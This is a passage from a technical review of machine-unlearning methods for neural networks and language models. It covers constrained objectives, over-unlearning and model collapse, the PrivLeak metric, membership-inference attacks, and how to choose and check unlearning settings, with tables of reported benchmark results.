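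The slower decay may not be why BLADE avoids collapse, because the two methods also differ in their privacy terms, the step size for λ and which weights they change. *BLADE* sweeps α from 0.01 to 1 on three other tests, and at α = 1 the update is symmetric. The combined score varied by at most about 0.07 across that range, so at least on those tests, BLADE did not need the slow decay to avoid collapse.

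Removing other parts did far more damage. The next table shows single runs on the Harry Potter books. The two memory scores range from 0 to 1.

| Version | Verbatim memory of the forgotten text | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.000 | 0.658 |
| No multiplier and no penalty | 0.002 | 0.092 |
| All weights trainable | 0.000 | 0.306 |
| Gradient ascent as the privacy term | 0.003 | 0.060 |
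| Forgetting in the three-step loop | 0.643 | 0.651 |

In the last version, λ grew without bound because three forgetting steps did more damage than one repair step could undo, and it eventually suppressed forgetting. With gradient ascent, the model instead lost nearly all its retained knowledge despite the limit, probably because λ couldn't rise fast enough to counter forgetting updates that never weaken. Even with a limit, then, the privacy term still needs a sensible minimum.

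On TOFU, BLADE had the best combined scores with the smaller Llama model, but that result is less impressive when compared with the retrained model. These are the figures for forgetting 1% of the authors.

| Model | Probability of forgotten answers | Overlap with forgotten answers | Utility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.166 | 0.414 | 0.597 | 0.655 |
| Primal-dual | 0.186 | 0.313 | 0.602 | 0.690 |
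| BLADE | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.599 | 0.808 |

The combined score rewards BLADE for being further from the retrained model. On a membership-inference score where zero is ideal, BLADE had 88 and the primal-dual method had −39. With 5% of the authors to forget, the scores were 51 and 5. *BLADE* cites its high retained accuracy as evidence that its positive scores reflect clean forgetting. But retained accuracy doesn't measure the model's behavior on the forget set, and a score well above zero normally indicates over-unlearning.

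### A limit on the forget loss

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, turn the problem around:

minimise the retain loss, subject to forget loss ≥ f

The user now chooses the amount of forgetting, f, and training keeps as much accuracy as it can. The multiplier moves to the forget loss, and its update becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ × (f − forget loss))

At the solution, λ is the rise in retain loss for each extra unit of forgetting. When λ reaches zero, SAUL skips the forgetting step and trains only on the retain set. If this training brings back some of the forgotten material and the forget loss drops below f, λ rises and forgetting starts again.

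Training continues to push the model to forget after it meets the limit, because λ falls back to zero only gradually. Suppose f is 10, ρ is 0.001, and the forget loss climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 20 steps. Over those steps, λ rises from zero to about 0.1. If the forget loss then stays at 12, λ needs another 50 steps to return to zero, and a short run could easily end before then.

SAUL also uses sharpness-aware steps on both losses. For the forget loss, it measures the loss at nearby weights where the forgotten answers are easiest to recover, and requires the limit to hold there. Choi and colleagues tested the parts separately on TOFU, with 1% of the authors to forget. Their accuracy score combines retained answers, questions about real authors, and world facts, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

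| Version | Combined accuracy | Real authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| No limit, ordinary forgetting steps | 61.2 | 47.6 |
| No limit, sharpness-aware forgetting steps | 57.3 | 41.4 |
| Limit, ordinary forgetting steps | 66.0 | 56.2 |
| Limit, sharpness-aware forgetting steps (SAUL) | 72.8 | 71.4 |

The answers from all four unlearned versions had almost no overlap with the forgotten ones, so the versions can be compared on accuracy. The limit added about 5 points with ordinary forgetting steps and 15 with sharpness-aware ones. Most of SAUL's gain came from questions about real authors, who resemble the invented ones but were not in the forget set. Choi and colleagues also added the limit to three existing methods, which improved by 2 to 5 points. These gains are probably a better guide to what the limit contributes by itself.

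With 10% of the authors to forget, SAUL scored 76.9, about the same as the primal-dual method's 77.1. An existing sharpness-based method scored 79.7 without the limit and 82.0 with it. The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour limiting one loss over the other, but it suggests that an adaptive limit on forgetting can preserve some accuracy.

Choi and colleagues set the limit f to 10 on TOFU. If the loss is an average per token, as is usual, a loss of 10 means the model typically gives each correct token a probability of about 0.005%. A model guessing evenly among 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8. In the *BLADE* results for the same Llama model and the same 1% of authors, the retrained model gave forgotten answers a probability of 0.166, which corresponds to a loss of roughly 1.8. SAUL's principle is to forget "enough, but no more than necessary". An f of 10 is far higher than necessary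 for removing training data, though the method also allows lower values.

### Retain data that resemble the forget set

A limit on the average retain loss can hide serious damage to a small part of the retain set. In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad categories, then removed "aquarium fish". Four other kinds of fish stayed in the retain set and made up about 4% of it. If accuracy on those four fell from 80% to zero, average accuracy over the retain set would drop by only about three points.

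They therefore divide the retain set into adjacent data, which resemble the forget set, and remote data, which don't. The first stage maximises the forget loss while requiring the loss on remote data to equal its original value. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, with λ starting at zero. Because the requirement is an equality, λ can become negative. It falls when the remote loss is below its original value, and a negative λ pushes that loss back up. This seems odd, since a lower retain loss is normally better, but it matters little when the network already fits the remote data almost perfectly.

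Cheng and colleagues leave the adjacent data out of the first stage because the gradients from that data conflict with forgetting, so accuracy on the adjacent data usually drops. The second stage restores this accuracy by following the gradient of the adjacent loss at each step, after removing the parts that would change the forget loss or the remote loss.

Keeping the average forget loss constant doesn't ensure that every image stays forgotten. Suppose four forgotten images each have a loss of 5 after the first stage. Repairing accuracy on the other fish could change these losses to 0, 0, 10 and 10. The average is still 5, but the network now recognises two of the images again. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues add the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the old and new losses. For two lists of equal length, this is calculated by sorting both, pairing them in order and averaging the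 squared differences. In the example, the squared distance is 25 even though the average loss is unchanged.

The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100. DELETE is a recent method designed to forget whole classes.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Further training on the retain set | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
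| MUNBa | 31.7% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Two-stage method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

DELETE destroyed the network's ability to recognise other fish, even though its average retained accuracy was excellent. The two-stage method kept almost all of that ability. Without the Wasserstein distance, accuracy on the other fish was even higher, at 87.0%, but the network still recognised 14.3% of the aquarium fish.

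The advantage was smaller on harder data. Cheng and colleagues also trained a language model on data in which toxic sentences about LGBTQ people were deliberately labelled normal. After unlearning, the model called 14% of such test sentences normal, down from 78%, while its accuracy on genuinely normal sentences about the same group fell from 95% to 86%. The best alternative, GDR, reached 20% and 84%, varying by about five points between runs. On a face data set, accuracy on the forgotten group fell from 81% to 25%, and accuracy on similar faces fell from 90% to 75%.

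Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, which makes sense for wrong labels but is the wrong target for an erasure request. A network retrained without aquarium fish would probably still put many of them in the "fish" group, because it would have learned from the other four kinds. Their separate treatment of similar data is more useful for privacy. A designer could also give that data its own limit and multiplier, although the conflict between the gradients might then make λ grow quickly.

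### Why the limit still has to be chosen

A tolerance is easier to interpret than a multiplier, but someone still has to choose it, and the values in these experiments vary widely between benchmarks. The first row of the table gives the settings for the primal-dual method in *BLADE*'s comparison.

| Method | What the number limits | TOFU | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | Highest retain loss | 0.3 | 1.5 |
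| BLADE | Highest retain loss, as a multiple of the starting value | 0.85 | 3.2 |
| SAUL | Lowest forget loss | 10 | 55 for books, 40 for news |

BLADE sets its limit by multiplying the average retain loss over its first three repair steps by a chosen factor. According to *BLADE*, this scaling removes the need for manual calibration across benchmarks, but the factor ranged from 0.85 to 3.2. At 0.85, the original model starts outside the limit, so Entesari and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on starting inside it, no longer applies, and the repair steps have to bring the loss down. At 3.2, the limit is very loose. If the starting loss were 0.5, the typical probability of a correct token could fall from 61% to 20% before the loss exceeded the limit.

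A rough choice may still be good enough. On the Harry Potter books, varying the factor from 0.75 to 3.2 changed BLADE's combined score by at most 0.07. But BLADE's lead over the next best method on that test was also about 0.07, so the tolerance could matter as much as the choice of method.

Choi and colleagues found f by grid search, much as one would tune a multiplier, and kept the values that reduced overlap with the forgotten answers to about 0.03. The same f of 10 worked for SAUL with 1%, 5% and 10% of the TOFU authors, which suggests that a limit may carry over between forget sets of different sizes. But it did not carry over to WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, where f was 0.0015 because the forgetting objective has a completely different scale.

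For an erasure request, f can naturally start at the model's loss on similar held-out data, and ε at the original model's retain loss plus whatever increase the company can accept. Because each limit constrains only one loss, a run can meet its tolerance on the retain set and still over-unlearn, or reach the right forget loss and still lose too much accuracy.

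## What is lost when the privacy term dominates

A privacy term that is weighted too heavily can destroy a model's general ability. It can also make the forgotten examples easier to spot than they were before unlearning. People whose data stays in the training set may also become more exposed, though that depends mostly on how closely the unlearned model fits their data and on who can query it.

### Collapse of general ability

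Gradient ascent gives the clearest evidence of collapse, because the pressure it puts on log p never weakens. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors. They measured the model's general utility and its "forget quality", the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, since the test then shows no clear difference between the models.

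With 5% of the authors to forget, utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly, then fell as the model moved past the retrained model's behaviour. With 1% to forget, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and dropped sharply afterwards, even when the loss included a retain term. With 5% or 10%, the peak never reached 0.05. The 1% test is also the easiest to pass, because two authors provide only 40 questions and a test on so few can miss a real difference. Stopping at the peak would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak occurs.

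The speed of the collapse is consistent with the earlier theorem for a simple classifier, which shows that the weights drift linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. With every constant set to 1, the weights drift a distance of 10 after 10 steps and 1,000 after 1,000 steps under gradient ascent, compared with 2.4 and 6.9 under NPO. The drift under NPO is also unbounded, but it is slow enough that the exact stopping time matters much less.

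In a small synthetic experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured the unlearned model's KL divergence from the retrained model. Gradient ascent reduced it on the forget set from 1.70 to below 0.005, an almost perfect match. But on the retain set the divergence kept growing, even with a retain term in the loss. With NPO and a retain term, it rose slowly and then levelled off.

Too little weight on the task term can even make forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with a retain loss and raised the retain multiplier from 0 to 5 while the model forgot 10% of the authors. Utility rose throughout, and forget quality also rose until the multiplier reached 2, then started to fall. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, much as a retrained model would. Larger forget sets needed larger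 retain multipliers. They used 5 to forget half the authors and 12 to forget 90% of them.

A model can also collapse between one check and the next. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the *MUSE* benchmark from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They stopped each unlearning run at the first epoch in which the model's knowledge of the retain set fell below that of a retrained model. On the news articles, gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term had already reduced this knowledge to zero by that check. With a retain term, performance still got worse as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and also over four successive deletion requests.

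Collapse still occurs in newer experiments. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) compared methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. A model that guessed would score about 25% on both tests in the table.

| Method | Biology questions (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73% | 65% |
| GradDiff | 27% | 26% |
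| SimNPO | 25% | 44% |
| NPO | 27% | 51% |
| GROM | 29% | 55% |

GradDiff lowered the score on the general knowledge test almost to guessing level, and even the best method lost ten points. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar fall to guessing level with a plain weighted sum. Limiting the retain loss doesn't rule out damage elsewhere. Entesari and colleagues did this in 2025 and still got incoherent answers on the forget set.

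Utility does not always collapse. When Batorski and colleagues used GradDiff to make a model forget 5% of the authors in the TOFU benchmark, utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.56. The models in these experiments are all small and open, and most were released in 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear how severe the problem would be in the largest models of 2026.

### The Streisand effect

A model can keep its general ability and still fail to protect the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues warned in 2019 that a poor forgetting method can make the forgotten images more noticeable. They called this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of a house made it famous.

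They demonstrated it with the entropy of a network's predictions. With ten classes, a prediction that gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally has an entropy of about 0.08. A 70–30 split between two classes has 0.61, and a uniform prediction has 2.30, the maximum. Golatkar and colleagues compared how these values were distributed over the forget set in different networks:

- The original network was as confident about the forget set as about the rest of its training data.
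- A retrained network was less confident about it.
- After Fisher or variational forgetting, the distribution was closer to the retrained network's.
- After training with random labels on the forget set, the entropies bunched together near the level of pure guessing.

In the last case, an attacker could find many of the forgotten images without knowing each image's normal entropy. Few ordinary photographs produce a near-uniform prediction, so the attacker would only have to pick out the images that do. A privacy term that targets a uniform prediction risks the same result, and a larger multiplier makes it more likely.

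A network can over-unlearn in its outputs, making them unusual, while its weights still hold information about the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues trained unlearned networks on the forget set again and counted the epochs until the loss reached a fixed level. Networks unlearned with random labelling or reversed gradient steps relearned the images very quickly. Those unlearned with the two noise-based methods took longer, closer to the time a retrained network needed.

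### Measuring overshoot with PrivLeak

PrivLeak, a score from Lee and colleagues, shows which way an unlearned model has missed the target:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

The AUC (area under the curve) summarises how well a membership attack separates forgotten texts from held-out ones. The attack scores each text by the probability the model assigns to its least likely tokens. Lee and colleagues define the AUC as the chance that a random forgotten text scores lower than a random held-out text. It is near 0 if the model clearly retains the forget set, 0.5 if the two groups score alike, and near 1 if the forgotten texts score abnormally low.

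On the news articles, the AUC was close to 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the retrained one. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.70 would have a PrivLeak of (0.70 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +49%. Positive scores indicate over-unlearning and negative scores under-unlearning. The last column of the next table gives the AUC for an attacker who can reverse the ranking when that works better.

| Model | AUC | PrivLeak | AUC in the better direction |
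|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | −100% | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.47 | 0% | 0.53 |
| Moderate over-unlearning | 0.70 | +49% | 0.70 |
| Severe over-unlearning | 0.98 | +109% | 0.98 |

The severely over-unlearned model reveals almost as much as the original, because the attacker only has to look for texts that are too unfamiliar to the model instead of too familiar.

In Lee and colleagues' tests on the news articles, PrivLeak was 108 for GradDiff and 106 for NPO with a retain loss. When they replaced the retain loss with a KL divergence that keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's, both scores became −96, almost as bad as before unlearning. Changing the task term moved the scores from one extreme to the other, so a ratio of multipliers that suits one task term may be badly wrong for another.

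Batorski and colleagues repeated the news test in 2026. The two memory columns and the last column show percentage overlap with the correct text.

| Method | Verbatim memory | Forgotten knowledge | PrivLeak | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.3 | 108.1 | 28.2 |
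| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 |
| GROM | 15.7 | 24.0 | −3.8 | 26.4 |

Models unlearned with GradDiff and NPO reproduced far less of the forgotten text than the retrained model did, which is a sign of over-unlearning. The NPO model nevertheless under-unlearned the facts, scoring 56.9 on the knowledge it was meant to lose, against 33.3 for the retrained model.

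GROM came closest to the retrained model on privacy, but it lost half the retained knowledge. It did much better on the Harry Potter books, with a PrivLeak of −0.2 and retained knowledge of 65.6, compared with 74.5 after retraining. A low PrivLeak is therefore possible without losing so much knowledge, at least on some data.

GROM avoids the endless push of gradient ascent because its privacy term has a fixed target. Instead of training, it calculates a single edit to one or more layers by minimising

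w_r × (average squared change on retained text) + w_f × (average squared distance from a target change on forgotten text) + μ × (squared size of the edit)

Suppose the edit is a single number P, the input is 1 for forgotten text and 0.5 for retained text, and the target is to lower the output on forgotten text by 4. With w_r = w_f = 1 and μ = 0.25, the best P is −4/(0.25 + 1 + 0.25), or about −2.7. With w_f = 10 it is −3.8, and no multiplier can take it past −4. The output on retained text changes by half as much as P, so raising w_f to 10 also increases the damage there from 1.3 to 1.9. The target also has to be right. On TOFU's 5% forget set, GROM's answers overlapped with the forgotten ones by only 5%, compared with 39% for the retrained model, so GROM clearly overshot in that case.

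A ruined model can also get a good PrivLeak score. In Lee and colleagues' run, gradient ascent scored 5.2, just outside the 5 points they allow, but the model had lost all the knowledge it was supposed to retain. If a model assigns every text an equally low probability, its outputs can't show which texts it was trained on. Averaging the scores doesn't solve this. Batorski and colleagues' combined score gives half its weight to retained knowledge and half to the three forgetting measures, yet the collapsed gradient-ascent model scores 46.6 and the working NPO model scores 40.7.

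Overshoot doesn't provide a safety margin either. When Batorski and colleagues stored the weights with 4 bits each, a common way to shrink a model, SimNPO's PrivLeak swung from +73 to −100, and its verbatim memory of the news articles rose from 2% to 39%. Rounding the weights undid many of the small changes that unlearning had made. GROM's PrivLeak stayed close to zero, at 0.5.

### A forgotten class that shows up in similar classes

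When the forget set is a whole class, the probabilities a network assigns to the remaining classes can reveal the forgotten class. As noted earlier, a network retrained without automobiles mostly labels images of them as trucks, so an unlearned network that spreads its guesses evenly can be distinguished from the retrained one even if it never answers "automobile".

Wang and colleagues base their attack on this difference. They train a simple classifier on test images to separate trucks from every other class except automobiles, using only the network's confidence in "truck". They then run the classifier on automobile images and count how many it classifies as not trucks. The attack needs no access to the training data.

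| Unlearning method | Automobiles exposed |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.1% |
| Boundary unlearning | 19.8% |
| Further training on the retain set | 22.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 75.9% |
| SalUn, which changes selected weights | 76.8% |
| Random labels | 80.7% |
| Removing the class's features | 94.4% |
| Further training with a penalty for sparse weights | 97.4% |

Methods that actively disrupt the forgotten class tend to do badly, but the last row shows that a gentler approach can fail too. If the privacy term only lowers the probability of "automobile", a larger privacy multiplier won't correct this kind of leak, because the term doesn't specify how to redistribute that probability among the other classes.

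### People whose data stays in the model

One person's deletion request may affect the privacy of others whose photographs remain in the training data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can query a network both before and after unlearning. The attacker could be the person who made the request, since checking that the deletion worked is a good reason to query both versions.

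For each image, the attack calculates how much the probability of the correct label changed. A network that has memorised a retained image might give it 0.99 both times, while an unseen image might go from 0.70 to 0.55. The attacker learns the typical changes from shadow networks, fits a bell curve to the changes in each group, and chooses the group whose curve makes the observed change more likely.

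Xue and colleagues removed 5% of the training data by retraining from scratch. They tested the attack on 500 retained and 500 unseen images, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares the attack with versions that use only one network's confidence.

| Data and network | Original only | Retrained only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
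| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, All-CNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The retrained network alone was hardly more revealing than the original, but giving the attack access to both networks added between 8 and 13 points. The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet18 are a little suspect, because retraining without 5% of the data reduced accuracy on unseen images from 81% to 67%. Deleting so little data shouldn't reduce accuracy that much, and such a large drop would make unseen images easier for the attack to recognise. On SVHN, however, accuracy fell by only about half a point and the attack still gained 12 points. Any second network trained on the same people's data would probably produce some of this gain, even if nobody had requested a deletion.

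Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*. They trained an attacker to classify examples as forgotten, retained or unseen, using the probability of the correct label before and after unlearning. They also ran an existing membership attack on each network separately. The table gives the percentage of retained CIFAR-10 images that each attack correctly identified with ResNet18.

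| Unlearning method | Existing attack, before | Existing attack, after | New attack, using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 80.3% | 92.9% | 96.1% |
| SCRUB | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.1% | 88.0% | 92.4% |

In Fu and colleagues' results, the retrained network looks much more revealing by itself, with a rise of over 12 points, although another table in the same paper puts the figure after retraining at 90.9%. Xue and colleagues found rises of less than 2 points. Different measures may explain much of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues count only retained images, so their percentage would also rise if the attack simply labelled more images as training data, including unseen ones. Xue and colleagues' measure penalises those false alarms and is probably the better guide to the risk from one network.

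Fu and colleagues suggest that removing the forget set lets training fit the retain set more closely. Their test of overfitting, which they measured as the gap between training and test accuracy, supports this. On CIFAR-10 they scored the new attack on retained images with F1, which accounts for false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The attack scored 45 when neither network overfitted much, 51 when only the original did, 58 when only the unlearned network did, and 59 when both did. It also became more accurate overall as the forget set grew, because a larger deletion changes the network's predictions more.

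The side effects also depend on the unlearning method. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) tracked a membership attack through every epoch of unlearning on four image and tabular data sets. Gradient ascent tended to make examples in both the forget set and the retain set harder to identify as training data. SFTC, which trains the network further on the retain set while disrupting its predictions on the forget set, could make retained examples easier to identify. SCRUB's side effects were small. The results also depended strongly on the learning rate.

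These findings complicate the advice to protect accuracy with a large task multiplier. If a large multiplier makes the network fit the retain set more closely without improving its predictions on unseen data, it may protect accuracy but reduce the privacy of the people in the retain set. Damage from the privacy term can instead increase their privacy. Xue and colleagues found their attack generally weaker after approximate unlearning than after retraining, and they think this is because approximate methods disturb retained data more. Better accuracy and closeness to the retrained model therefore don't guarantee better privacy for everyone, though that is hardly a reason to prefer a damaged network.

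The extra risk therefore seems most serious when an attacker can compare the model's old and new versions, or when unlearning increases overfitting. If an attacker sees only the new version and it fits the retain set no more closely than before, Xue and colleagues' results suggest that the risk hardly changes. A company can reduce the risk by withdrawing the old version, but not once people have downloaded it.

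Standard defences help but have drawbacks. Fu and colleagues tested three of them on CIFAR-10, using a small network that unlearned by retraining. Their attack chooses among three groups, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Defence | Attack accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Show only the predicted label | 53.3% | 68.0% |
| Dropout, which switches off random units in training | 43.9% | 63.2% |
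| Differentially private training, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% |

Dropout removed most of the attacker's advantage while lowering accuracy by about five points, and Fu and colleagues consider it the best compromise. Differentially private training, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the combined gradient, almost eliminated the advantage but lowered accuracy by 18 points. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy by between 33 and 43 points.

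### When the aim is to remove knowledge

Overshoot matters less when a company wants to remove dangerous knowledge. An attacker gains little by discovering that a model was once trained on texts about viruses, and the company may have announced the removal anyway. The retrained model is also a less natural target, because a model that never saw those texts might still work out the dangerous answers from other texts.

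The privacy multiplier, which in this case is a forgetting multiplier, can therefore be set higher than would be appropriate for an erasure request. A sensible rule is to raise it only until the model can no longer help or general ability reaches the lowest acceptable level. In the biology test, GradDiff and NPO both reduced accuracy to 27%, but the MMLU score was 26% after GradDiff and 51% after NPO, so GradDiff's additional damage to general ability did not make the model any safer on this test.

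Even for dangerous knowledge, the natural point to stop unlearning is when the model does no better than guessing, which is about 25% accuracy on questions with four possible answers. A model that scored 0% would have to recognise the correct answers to avoid them, and a user could find them by asking which answer it considers least likely. Safe-looking outputs are also not enough if rounding the weights can bring the knowledge back, as it did with the news articles SimNPO had unlearned. For dangerous knowledge, such recovery is more serious than a poor PrivLeak score, because the attacker wants the content itself.

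In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use unlearning to make models fairer or harder to fool with slightly altered inputs. They are not trying to hide which examples were in the training data, but a correction that goes too far can still reverse a bias, so that the model favours the group it used to disadvantage. On a census data set, they removed one training example at a time and measured the effect on a linear model. About half of the examples made the model less fair, most of them only slightly. Removing the worst 20% entirely would over-correct for many borderline cases and leave other harmful examples untouched.

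Qiao and colleagues therefore replace the single multiplier on the forget set with a separate weight change for every training example. In the simplest case, the change is

ε = I / (2λ)

where I is the estimated change in bias from removing that example, and λ penalises large changes in weight. An ε of −1 removes the example completely. With λ = 0.01, an example with I = −0.02 gets an ε of −1, while one with I = −0.001 gets −0.05 and keeps 95% of its influence. Two limits prevent overshoot: the total correction can't exceed the bias that the model started with, and the estimated loss on validation data can't rise. In their experiments this generally improved fairness and robustness more than all-or-nothing removal did, with less damage to accuracy. It would not satisfy an erasure request, however, because a person who asks a company to delete their data is not asking it to keep 95% of that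 data's influence.

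## Choosing a setting and checking it

A company that unlearns data to avoid retraining has no retrained model to compare the result with. It can try several multipliers and keep the best model, but it needs a way to score the models using the data it has. It also needs a separate check on the model it chooses, because a model can score well for the wrong reasons.

### Matching unseen data while guarding accuracy

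Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, choose the setting with the lowest value of

(1 − w) × |forget loss − unseen loss| + w × (rise in validation error)

Both losses are the unlearned network's average cross-entropy loss. The unseen loss is computed on held-out validation images from the classes in the forget set. The last term is the increase in the share of misclassified validation images since before unlearning, or zero if that share fell. Alon and Dar write λ for w, but w only affects which setting is chosen and is not used in training.

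The unseen images stand in for the missing retrained model. A retrained network was not trained on the forget set, so its loss on that set should be about the same as on other unseen images of the same classes. Because the formula uses the size of the gap, both over-unlearning and under-unlearning make the score worse.

This works only if the two groups of images are comparable. If one person's photographs are unusually dark, even a retrained network would have a higher loss on them than on typical validation images. As noted earlier, unseen images are also the wrong standard when the forget set is a whole class.

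Choosing w again means balancing two quantities with different units. For privacy, Alon and Dar mostly set w to 0.1 or 0.2. When w is 0.1, a rise in error of nine percentage points adds 0.009 to the score, the same as a loss gap of 0.01. Few companies would give up nine points of accuracy to close such a small gap, so it seems safer to set a firm limit on lost accuracy first and then minimise the gap.

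When the goal is to remove biased labels, Alon and Dar replace the gap with the error on the forget set, which they try to maximize. For most methods, they also score the network after every epoch and keep the best-scoring version, so they are choosing the length of training as well as the multipliers.

They used this procedure to study how network size affects unlearning. They varied the width of three image networks and used five methods, including SCRUB and NegGrad+, to unlearn between 200 and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. This took 64,656 unlearning runs, partly because SCRUB alone had at least 100 combinations of settings to try for each network.

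Networks wide enough to fit almost all their training data usually gave the best results, with much better privacy and a reasonable loss of accuracy. Narrow networks gained little, and some ended with good privacy only because they had memorised little in the first place. Alon and Dar attribute the wide networks' advantage to their ability to change predictions in a small region around each forgotten image without changing them elsewhere. They checked this on two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images, and the wide networks' changes were usually more local.

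To test privacy, Alon and Dar report a membership attack that uses only an image's loss, but they had already chosen the settings that made the average losses match. Good results against this attack are therefore partly due to that selection. An attack that uses gradients, or one that treats each image separately, would be a harder test.

### A worked selection

Suppose the company with 100 photographs to forget tries five privacy multipliers. The original network has a retain accuracy of 95.0%, a forget loss of 0.10 and an unseen loss of 0.50. The attacker is equally likely to receive a forgotten or an unseen photograph, and guesses "forgotten" when the network's loss on it is low. All the numbers are invented.

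| λ | Retain accuracy | Forget loss | Unseen loss | Gap | Attacker is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.0% | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 94.8% | 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.21 | 58% |
| 1 | 94.0% | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.03 | 51% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 39% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 2.40 | 0.95 | +1.45 | 17% |

The best choice for an erasure request is λ = 1, where the network responds to the forgotten photographs almost as it does to unseen ones and the attacker's success is closest to 50%. Choosing by accuracy alone would give λ = 0.1, at which the network has hardly forgotten anything. The attack score is lowest at λ = 10, but an attacker who reversed the rule and guessed "forgotten" when the loss is high would be right 83% of the time.

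In this table, Alon and Dar's score, with retain error in place of validation error, also selects λ = 1 for any w up to about 0.95. However, the score can favor a ruined network. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of 2.3 on every photograph, so its gap is zero. Its accuracy is 10%, a rise in error of 0.85, and with w = 0.1 its score is 0.085. That is worse than the 0.028 for λ = 1 but better than the other four rows. If the company hadn't tried λ = 1, the score would have selected the ruined network. A minimum accuracy of, say, 93% would rule it out.

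The gap changes from negative to positive between λ = 1 and λ = 3, so the search can be narrowed to that range. A straight line between those two results on a logarithmic scale crosses zero near λ = 1.1, but 100 photographs are too few to justify that much precision. If losses vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 1, the average forget loss has a standard error of 0.1, so a gap of −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero. Repeating λ = 1 with different random seeds would be more useful than refining λ further.

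If the company can't accept losing more than half a point of accuracy, it has to use λ = 0.3, which clearly under-unlearns. It should then look for a better method instead of a better multiplier.

### How researchers tune language models

For language models, each trial takes longer and there are more settings to choose. *Learning What to Forget*, which describes its procedure in unusual detail, mainly uses Bayesian optimisation, where the results of earlier trials determine which settings to try next. On TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, each method got 50 trials on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, starting from its inventors' recommended settings. The search covered the learning rate, multipliers between 0.1 and 5 on both loss terms, and any settings specific to the method. The final search over learning rates alone, described earlier, used a model with 8 billion weights.

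The full evaluation uses another language model to judge answers to paraphrased questions. One pass costs about $180, so running it in each of 50 trials would have cost about $9,000 per method, which was too expensive. The search instead used a cheaper measure called extraction strength, which *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) recommends. It measures how little of a correct answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75, and one that needs none of them scores 1. The search maximised the score on retained answers minus the score on forgotten ones.

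Wang and colleagues tested whether each measure ranked unlearned models in much the same way before and after an attack, such as a jailbreak prompt or a short period of retraining on some of the forgotten data. They chose extraction strength because it was the most reliable overall. It has an obvious flaw, though, because a model that recites the whole answer but gets the last token wrong scores zero, the same as a model that has forgotten everything.

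This flaw may explain a mismatch in *Learning What to Forget*. The paper's method, ATWU, learns which tokens to target in the text to be forgotten, while another method, FUNDIAL, targets nouns. The judged score is the percentage improvement in forgetting minus the percentage loss on retained answers.

| Method | Stand-in score | Judged score |
|---|---|---|
| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 60.7 |
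| WGA | 0.696 | 41.5 |
| ATWU | 0.717 | 78.1 |

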